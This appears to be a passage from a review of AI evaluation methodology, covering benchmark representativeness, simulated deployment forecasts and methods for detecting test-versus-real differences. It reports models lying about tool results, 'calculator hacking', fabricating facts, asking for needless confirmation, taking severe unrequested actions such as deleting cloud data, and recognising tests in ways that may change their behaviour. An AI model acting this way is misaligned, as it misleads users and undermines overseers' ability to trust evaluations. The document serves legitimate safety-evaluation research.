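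These ratios of more than three to one partly reflect how narrow the benchmarks are. Prompts about a few harmful subjects will resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation, even if some users ask about those subjects. It would help to know how similar the chat queries are to one another. Kaur also measured distances between whole collections, and found that AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as they are from the chat queries. That result is hard to reconcile with Kaur's description of the two benchmarks as samples from one narrow, partly redundant region.

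If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below 0.57%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. The result sets no upper limit on the rate in ordinary use, because the harm could be concentrated in requests that users make often but the test rarely includes. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with a weapon and still give dangerous medical advice to someone who asks in good faith.

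A hostile test can also overstate how often a model gives harmful answers in ordinary use, because few users send hostile prompts. It can also make comparisons between models misleading. A model that refuses anything suspicious will look safest on the test, but it may refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Kaur compared the wording of test prompts and real ones, not how models respond to them, so the study does not show how large either error is.

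The chat queries represent only ordinary use. Kaur states that the figures do not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this. Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would weaken the evidence further.

### Tidy tasks

A test can contain the right types of task and still make each one easier than it is in practice. This is the within-type term of the error formula. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, tried to measure this difference. Its tasks came with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR gave each task a "messiness" score, with one point for each of 16 features that often make real work harder, such as an unfamiliar situation, a limited resource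 or the need to coordinate in real time.

METR's test tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, with each extra point of messiness lowering the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. Because METR tested nothing as messy as writing a research paper, the data cannot support extending this trend to a score of 9, where it would put the success rate about 47 points lower than at the average score.

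Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. Success was higher on the tidier tasks, but the trend was not visibly different. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between old and new models, but it does not show that two models released in the same month would rank the same on messy work. METR also rated existing tasks for messiness instead of making messy versions of tidy ones, so the messier tasks may have been harder for other reasons.

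The same work included a small trial on five jobs that METR's staff had needed to do. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers because they lacked the maintainers' background knowledge. One job, adding simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. A test that supplies all the necessary background in its instructions leaves out this kind of difficulty, though the trial was too small to show how common it is.

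These results describe models from early 2025 and before. METR added more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, leaving little room to measure stronger models. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model would complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

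That page still calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work, and adds that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. But it gives no newer figure for the effect of messiness, and the 8 points per feature may not hold for current models.

### Training for the test

A test that matches real use when it first appears can become less informative as developers respond to it. Suppose a developer knows that a popular coding benchmark consists mostly of bug fixes. It can train its model to fix bugs and neglect explanations, even if it never sees the benchmark's items. The model's score is still an accurate measure of how well it fixes bugs, but becomes a poorer guide to how well it does other tasks.

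*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants good average performance on all tasks that matter to society, weighted by how much each one matters. These weights play the role of P, but the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. It announces how it will choose and score test tasks, and the developer then decides what to train for. The paper proves that if the evaluator always uses a fixed, published set that leaves some tasks out, the developer's best choice is not always the best one for society.

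Their remedy is to keep the tasks private and draw one at random. A developer who does not know what will come up has a reason to train for everything that might. Let Q′ be the mix of tasks that the developer expects. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4 · B · TV(P, Q′)

where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one mix into the other.

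This limit is loose. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula adds nothing once more than a quarter of the weight is in the wrong place. At least 49% of the weight is in the wrong place between SWE-Bench Pro and the JetBrains messages, so the theorem would give JetBrains users no useful guarantee if a developer expected private tests to resemble SWE-Bench Pro.

Keeping tests private also becomes harder over time. A score based on one task is very noisy, so evaluators want to use more, but developers learn something about the mix of tasks from each one revealed. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, the limit on the loss after t rounds grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of possible tasks. Evaluators can counteract this by finding types of task they have missed and adding them to the test, for example by looking through users' reports of failures.

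Truong and colleagues simulated this with a pattern of skills drawn from 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro. The loss grew every round when the evaluator kept the same mix, but rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected it.

These results do not show how real developers behave. The simulated developer has a fixed total amount of skill, so getting better at one task means getting worse at another. In real training, practice on bug fixes might also improve a model's explanations, which would reduce the harm. If every developer trains for the published tasks, scores will tend to overstate performance on everything else. Comparisons between models become less reliable when some developers do this more than others, because a model with broader training can score lower on the test but serve users better. To find out how often that happens, evaluators would have to compare the same models on published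 tasks and on new ones from real use.

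## Testing on random samples of real use

The most direct way to make a test match real use is to draw its tasks at random from records of that use. If every recorded task is equally likely to be selected, each type of task makes up about the same share of the sample as of the records, so Q differs from P only by chance.

A random sample matches real use, on average, in every characteristic of the tasks, including those nobody has thought of. A test with the right shares of new features, bug fixes and explanations can still have clearer bug reports than real use. A random sample of the software company's requests contains about the right proportion of vague reports, even if nobody has noticed that vagueness matters. Both terms in the error formula are zero on average, because the shares match and the tasks within each type come from the same pool.

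A random sample can still be too small, leave out tasks that the company isn't allowed to look at, or go out of date. Someone also has to grade the answers, and real requests rarely come with an answer key.

### How many tasks are enough

The estimated gap between A and B is the average difference between their scores on each sampled task. If the grades are simply right or wrong, each difference is 1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96·σ/√n either side of the estimate. To bring that distance down to a margin m, the evaluator needs

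n = (1.96 · σ / m)²

When the gap is small, σ is roughly the square root of the share of tasks on which exactly one system succeeds, so a σ of 0.6 means the two systems get different results on about 36% of tasks. With that σ, an evaluator needs about 13,800 tasks for a margin of 1 point, 3,460 for 2 points, and 550 for 5 points. The required sample size hardly depends on how many requests the product handles, so 3,460 tasks work about as well for ten million requests as for a hundred thousand. A company that samples whole sessions needs more tasks because requests in the same session lead to one another and are not independent.

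The same sample gives a much less precise estimate for any single type of task. If a type makes up 1% of requests, about 35 of the 3,460 tasks would be of that type, and the margin of error on its gap would be about 20 points.

Detecting rare harms requires much larger samples. If a harm occurs at rate r, the chance of not seeing it in n independent draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no harm in 3,460 answers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.09%. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million with the same confidence would take about 30 million harmless answers.

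### Tasks that cannot enter the sample

Privacy rules, contracts and technical limits often keep part of real use out of the sample. Let f be the share of real tasks left out. The error in the estimated gap is then

Error = f · (gap on included tasks − gap on excluded tasks)

Suppose a contract forbids the software company to examine requests that involve a client's code, which make up 20% of the total. If A leads by 3 points on the other requests and trails by 12 on client code, the sample will show A ahead by 3 points even though the two are tied across all requests. Drawing more tasks from the permitted 80% won't reveal the problem.

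### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that is about to release a model has no records of how people use it, but it does have records from the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them. In a *deployment simulation*, the company replays recent real conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave in use. The aim is to estimate how often the model will misbehave, not how well it does its work, but the reason for random sampling is the same. The method has five steps:

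1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. The team runs an automated search of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that it has not seen before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind and measures how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
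5. After release, the team applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The simulation stops after one reply, although a real user would react to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or sexual material, and the other nine covered conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned or mentioning that it was in a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

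OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, enterprise accounts, the API and Codex, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT use. The sample can't show whether people who withhold their data make more sensitive requests.

The main test was GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

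### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Models fail far more often on this test than in ordinary use, but it might still predict whether a new model will misbehave more or less often than the last one. A later section covers the wider dispute over such tests.

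Over the three releases, the real rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

The difference is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of zero. The test therefore predicted no direction, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. In 14 further cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine. Random sampling probably predicts large changes better, but the evidence comes from few cases.

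The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation because some categories are always much more common than others.

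For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than a crude forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the score the team had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI stresses the large changes because they matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and a forecast of no change necessarily does badly on the ones that did change.

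The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

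The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the result. The least accurate forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

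After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two errors in the figures they had used for comparison. Correcting them made the simulation look worse, raising the p-value for its advantage over Challenging Prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. The team states that the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the requests the same as in real use, so a large difference from the real rates suggested a problem with the simulation. To isolate the effect of different requests, the team also compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in conversations taken from GPT-5.2.

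The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different kind of software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since corrected. A random sample gives an evaluator the right requests, but the model also needs the instructions, tools and software it will have in use.

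Later simulations were more accurate. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test that replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using the same model. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. These figures measure how faithful the simulation was, not how well it predicted a new release's behavior. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation too much.

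The July report also compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying the same conversations with both, which removes errors that affect the two models equally. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release, but the team established this only afterwards. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the search would find rare misbehaviour.

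For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of 3/n would give an upper limit of about 0.0004%, but only if the search could recognise a behaviour from a single example. The team assumed that the search would need ten examples, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, any of which it might miss. These assumptions raised the limit to about 0.003%, or 20 expected occurrences in the sample.

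OpenAI says its approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one example on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators can sample risky conversations more often and correct for this with importance weights, but they still need tests aimed at specific dangers.

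### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI reports that this has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses from real use, simulated use and traditional tests, including SWE-Bench, AIME and tests for scheming. They asked a separate run of GPT-5.2 to judge whether each transcript came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, the model cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

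A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about that while answering. Another monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being evaluated. It found them in 26.8% of responses to the scheming tests, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. It found none in responses to the capability tests, including SWE-Bench and AIME, even though GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of those as tests. The figures near 100% therefore overstate how often recognition is likely to affect behaviour.

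The comparison also left out Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations too. The comparison's results are a reason to prefer real requests to invented ones, but they don't show that a random sample of real requests is harder to recognise than a deliberately difficult one.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. One job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. The evaluator often cannot restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

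OpenAI's solution is a *tool simulator*, a language model that supplies the results a tool would have returned. In Williams and colleagues' study, the simulator could consult the original session and a database of past tool calls. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was during the session, and it had read-only access to network services. The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

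Another model then had to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. With all four aids, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without the aids. System cards for later models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, reported a rate of about 42%.

Whether a simulation reproduces the real rate of misbehaviour matters more than whether it fools a judge. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the simulated and real rates agreed just about within their margins of error. In the July report's check on a new model, the simulation showed GPT-5.6 Sol taking severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use found increases of similar size. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6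 Sol, so this was not a forecast from the old model's traffic alone.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. An action is severe if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference of 39 flags has a 95% margin of error of about 20, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

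It is harder to rule out that the models recognized the test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation on 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's on 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced those sessions, so the increase may partly reflect how Astra reasons rather than a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed such awareness and still found about 57% fewer severe flags for Astra. But this check misses any awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does. The close match between real and simulated chats for GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence about newer agents.

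### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers usually cannot sample a company's private records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. A random sample of WildChat represents those participants at that time, not current users.

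Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The misbehaviour rates they estimated from these were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than chance.

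Outsiders also cannot see the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misaligned conduct. Without that reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the team could not rule out chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the work to five OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, even though the WildChat users had been talking to much older models. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 that they give for all misaligned conduct, so they probably averaged the errors in different ways. About two thirds of the conversations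 they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios aimed at serious misconduct. The rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Random old chats may be enough to rank models on overall alignment. But Sheahan and Carroll also note that common faults, such as invented facts, may drive both rankings. In that case, the agreement is little evidence of how the models compare on rare and serious misconduct.

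### Real use keeps changing

Even a perfect sample reflects only past use, and the mix of requests can change quickly, as Anthropic's figures on weekends and tax season showed earlier. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, which helps average out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

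Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such changes in WildChat's English prompts using MAUVE, which rates the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Collections drawn at random from the whole dataset scored 0.96 on average. Collections from different periods scored 0.54, and the score fell as the time between them grew. Collections from different groups of users scored 0.61, and those from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05.

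They then trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. They also trained a second copy of each model on prompts that matched the test. The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, that the mismatched model lost, averaged over the three kinds of change. It is not a 73% fall in performance.

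Time alone had a much smaller effect. When only the period differed, the mismatched model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. When the user group or place differed, it lost 87% to 88% and won no more than 2%. The amount of change in the prompts does not explain this pattern, since user groups differed less than periods did, as measured by MAUVE. The design may explain part of it, because the matched model in the comparisons over time trained on every period up to the test, so the two models' training data had much in common.

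The study gives good evidence that requests change measurably within a year. It gives less evidence about how quickly a test score goes out of date, because it varied the models' training data rather than comparing finished models on old and new requests.

A new model can also change what people ask for. If the old model could not carry out a long job unattended, its records will contain few requests for such jobs, and drawing a larger sample from them would not fix this gap in coverage. OpenAI tested its forecasts on successive models in the GPT-5 series, whose users had broadly similar tools. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

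## Using language models to find how test tasks differ from real ones

An evaluator can compare the test with a random sample of real requests, but still has to know what to look for. Slinko and colleagues counted 16 task types they had chosen in advance. A count like that can't show that real bug reports often leave out what the program should have done. Someone who read both sets of tasks might notice this, but few teams have time to read thousands of tasks, so researchers have tried having language models read them.

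### Proposing differences and checking them

The usual method is *propose-and-verify*. The software company could apply it to a coding benchmark and a random sample of its developers' requests in five steps:

1. The company divides the tasks from each source at random into a *discovery set*, which it uses to look for differences, and a *confirmation set*, which it uses to check them. Requests from the same session stay together, so that near-copies don't end up in both sets.
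2. A language model reads tasks from both discovery sets and proposes differences in plain words, such as "asks about existing code".
3. A second model reads tasks from the confirmation sets, with no information about their source, and labels whether each description fits.
4. For each description, the company subtracts the share of test tasks that fit from the share of real tasks that fit.
5. It keeps the differences that are too large to be due to chance, after allowing for the number of descriptions it tried.

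Suppose "asks about existing code" fits 25% of 400 real requests and 6% of 400 test tasks. The difference is 19 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Labelling errors usually make a difference look smaller. If the second model labels 90% of tasks correctly, both when the description fits and when it doesn't, a true difference of 19 points will appear as about 15. But errors can also create a difference if they are more common in one source, perhaps because real requests are vaguer, so a person should check some labels from each source.

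The correction in step 5 matters because a model can propose almost unlimited descriptions. If the two sources were identical and the company tested 60 descriptions at the 5% level, about three would pass by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common remedy, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i·q/m. It keeps that description and every one with a smaller p-value. Under standard assumptions, on average no more than a share q of the differences it keeps will be false. With 60 descriptions and q at 5%, a single description passes on its own only if its p-value is below about 0.0008, but ten can all pass if the largest of their p-values is below 0.0083.

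### How the method developed

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, introduced the basic method of using a language model to describe how two collections of texts differ. GPT-3 accepted only short prompts, so they showed it five texts from each collection at a time and gathered 60 proposed differences. A second model checked each one on 400 random pairs of texts.

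They tested the system on 54 pairs of collections whose difference people had already described. With GPT-3 alone, at least one of its five best descriptions was close to the human one in 7% of cases. Adding the second model raised this to 31%, and training GPT-3 to propose differences raised it to 61%. A larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%. The researchers judged the matches themselves, without knowing which system had written each description.

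The system also exposed a misunderstanding about a dataset called SUBJ, which several research teams had used to test whether models can tell subjective from objective text. The system described the "objective" texts as film plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews, which matches how the dataset's creators had collected them.

The following year, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, extended the method by splitting the data into exploration and validation halves and telling the model what the user wanted to learn. They rated 79% of its proposals as relevant when it was given the goal and 52% when it was not. The system produced 3,296 findings, but checking them with human labels was expensive, so the team picked 21 that looked promising. Only 13 passed on fresh data after the Benjamini–Hochberg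 correction. Some of the other eight may have been real differences that were too small to detect with the samples used, but a finding that looks convincing in the exploration half still needs checking.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same steps more strictly, though it compares the outputs of two models rather than two sets of tasks. One language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how a modified model differs from the original. Another model then uses this description to judge whether the original or the modified model wrote each of a set of unseen replies. The pipeline tests whether these judgements beat chance and controls the false discovery rate at 5%. It costs about nine cents per description. To compare tasks, the second model would judge whether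 each task came from the test or from real use.

When Pope's team gave a model an artificial personality, the pipeline identified it in every run. It also reported no differences when a model trained to forget Harry Potter answered personality questions, where there was probably little to find, because none of the 135 proposed differences passed. On a different set of prompts, about 10 of 50 passed, so a finding of no differences applies only to the prompts tested.

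Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the model's free proposals with a fixed list of features. A sparse autoencoder splits a language model's internal activity into separate features, and theirs had about 61,500 labeled features. To compare two collections of texts, they count how often each feature is active in each collection. In their tests, asking a language model for differences cost two to eight times as much as this method. In a related test, they hid a few artificial patterns among 1,000 texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The language model found them inconsistently when the texts were reordered.

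The advantage of fixed lists is less clear in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the two approaches on pairs of models and found them about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were more general. For example, the language model reported that one model "uses tables", while the autoencoder method picked out the characters that draw them. A company can more easily count how often a general description applies in its own logs.

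### Training a classifier to tell the two apart

An evaluator can also train a classifier to tell test tasks from real ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The evaluator combines equal numbers of tasks from each source, labels them by source, shuffles them and holds back n of them. The evaluator then trains the classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on the held-back tasks. If the two sources have the same distribution of tasks, the classifier can do no better than guessing, so its accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 held-back tasks, that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% would suggest that the sources differ.

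Accuracy near 50% suggests that the test tasks match the real ones but does not prove it, because the classifier may be too crude or the sample too small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would detect a difference about 41% of the time with 200 held-back tasks and 94% of the time with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method works poorly on small datasets because tasks used to train the classifier can't also be used for the test.

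High accuracy in telling test tasks from real ones shows that the two sources differ and puts a lower limit on how much. If the true accuracy, averaged over the two sources, is a, at least a share 2a − 1 of the tasks in one source would have to be replaced to match the mix in the other. For example, a rule that labels every feature request and bug fix as a test task, and everything else as real use, would be right for about 94% of SWE-Bench Pro and 55% of the JetBrains messages. Its average accuracy is 74.5%, so the lower limit is 49%.

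The classifier's accuracy does not show how the test tasks differ from real ones. To find out, the evaluator can read the tasks that the classifier labels most confidently, or combine the classifier with a language model. Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system used a classifier to choose the most distinctive texts to show GPT-3.

A language model can also tell real conversations from tests without special training, as GPT-5.2 did when OpenAI asked it to. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models one transcript from real use and one from a scenario that Petri had generated, and asked which was more realistic. The simulated transcript was judged more realistic between 1% and 14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected if the two kinds were indistinguishable.

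Such a result may reflect the setting as well as the tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these causes with tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of a coding agent. An odd request may make a model suspect a test even in real use, so if such requests are equally common in both, the test is still representative in that respect. Clues in the simulated setting are a different problem because they appear only in the test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues ran coding scenarios inside the software of a real coding agent, the simulated transcripts' win rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 21%. The software and its instructions therefore accounted for part of the difference.

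### Features that differ and features that matter

As the error formula implies, a feature that differs between test tasks and real ones biases a comparison of two systems only if the performance gap between the systems varies with that feature.

Suppose 90% of real requests and 10% of test tasks have a casual tone. If a casual tone lowers the success rates of systems A and B by ten points each, A's measured lead over B is still correct. If it lowers only A's success rate, the test overstates A's lead by eight points. A classifier would detect the same difference in tone in both cases.

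*RealSWE* compared 718 requests from a public collection of developers' sessions with 1,229 benchmark problems. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the problems were formal, so a classifier could tell them apart about 90% of the time from tone alone. But changing a request's style affected success only slightly, and the effect varied between models.

To find out whether a feature matters, evaluators need the systems' results. They can sort existing tasks by the feature, or rewrite tasks to change it. (Searches that use the systems' scores to pick tasks work in the other direction, starting from the gap.)

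### Sorting tasks by one feature

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) sorted the questions in two older benchmarks by each of six features and cut each ordering into ten equal slices. They scored 125 models on slices of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and ten models on slices of MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also scored the models on 200 random subsets of the same size.

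The score columns give the typical variation between slices, in points. The ranking columns give the number of slices, out of ten, on which the models' ranking changed by more than chance would explain.

| Feature | Score, SQuAD | Score, MNLI | Ranking, SQuAD | Ranking, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 12.5 | 21.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Discriminability | 10.6 | 7.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Ambiguity | 8.3 | 4.9 | 3 | 0 |
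| Label noise | 6.6 | 7.7 | 9 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Random subsets | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Length made little difference, so the models would probably rank about the same on a version of either benchmark with unrealistically long texts. But difficulty made a large difference. Two leading models had the same overall score on SQuAD, but one was better on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

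The features with the largest effects are the hardest to measure in real use. Kovatchev and Lease calculated difficulty from the correct answers and the predictions of trained models. Discriminability, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, requires results from many models. Label noise is how much people disagree about the answer. A company with only an unanswered request could calculate just length and perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model), which had the least effect. They may matter more for today's agents, whose work can be far longer and more varied than a reading question.

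Sorting also can't separate the effects of features that occur together. If long tasks tend to involve unfamiliar code, a drop in success on long tasks might be due to their length or to the unfamiliar code.

### Rewriting tasks

Rewriting addresses this problem by changing one feature of a task and keeping the rest the same. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a small scale in 2022. Their system had found that spam in a collection of text messages contained more links than ordinary messages did. They ran ten of their own work messages that contained links through a spam filter trained on the collection. The filter marked all ten as spam, but marked none as spam after they removed the links.

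*RealSWE* did this on a larger scale, for 381 coding tasks. Real requests were casual and gave little information. Of these requests, 88% stated the problem with at most minor additions, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. The researchers used a language model to divide each benchmark problem into kinds of information, such as the steps that reproduce a bug, and rewrite it in the style of a real request. This let them add or remove each kind of information separately.

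Saying what the program should do instead raised success on bug fixes by about 8 points, and explaining why a new feature was needed raised success by up to 7. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's setup had no measurable benefit. Therefore, only a small part of the differences between the two sources affects success.

With realistic requests, the seven models' success rates fell by an average of 6.4 points. The drops ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points, so the gap between any two models changed by no more than about four. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first, while MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second. MiMo's lead over the third model was only half a point, less than the margins of error on their scores. The shorter, realistic requests clearly lowered scores, but the evidence that they changed which model was better is weak.

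The fall in scores may be larger than it would be in real use. *RealSWE* used only the first request of each session, although developers can add details later. It also kept the same automated tests, which could fail an agent for not meeting a requirement that the shortened request no longer mentioned.

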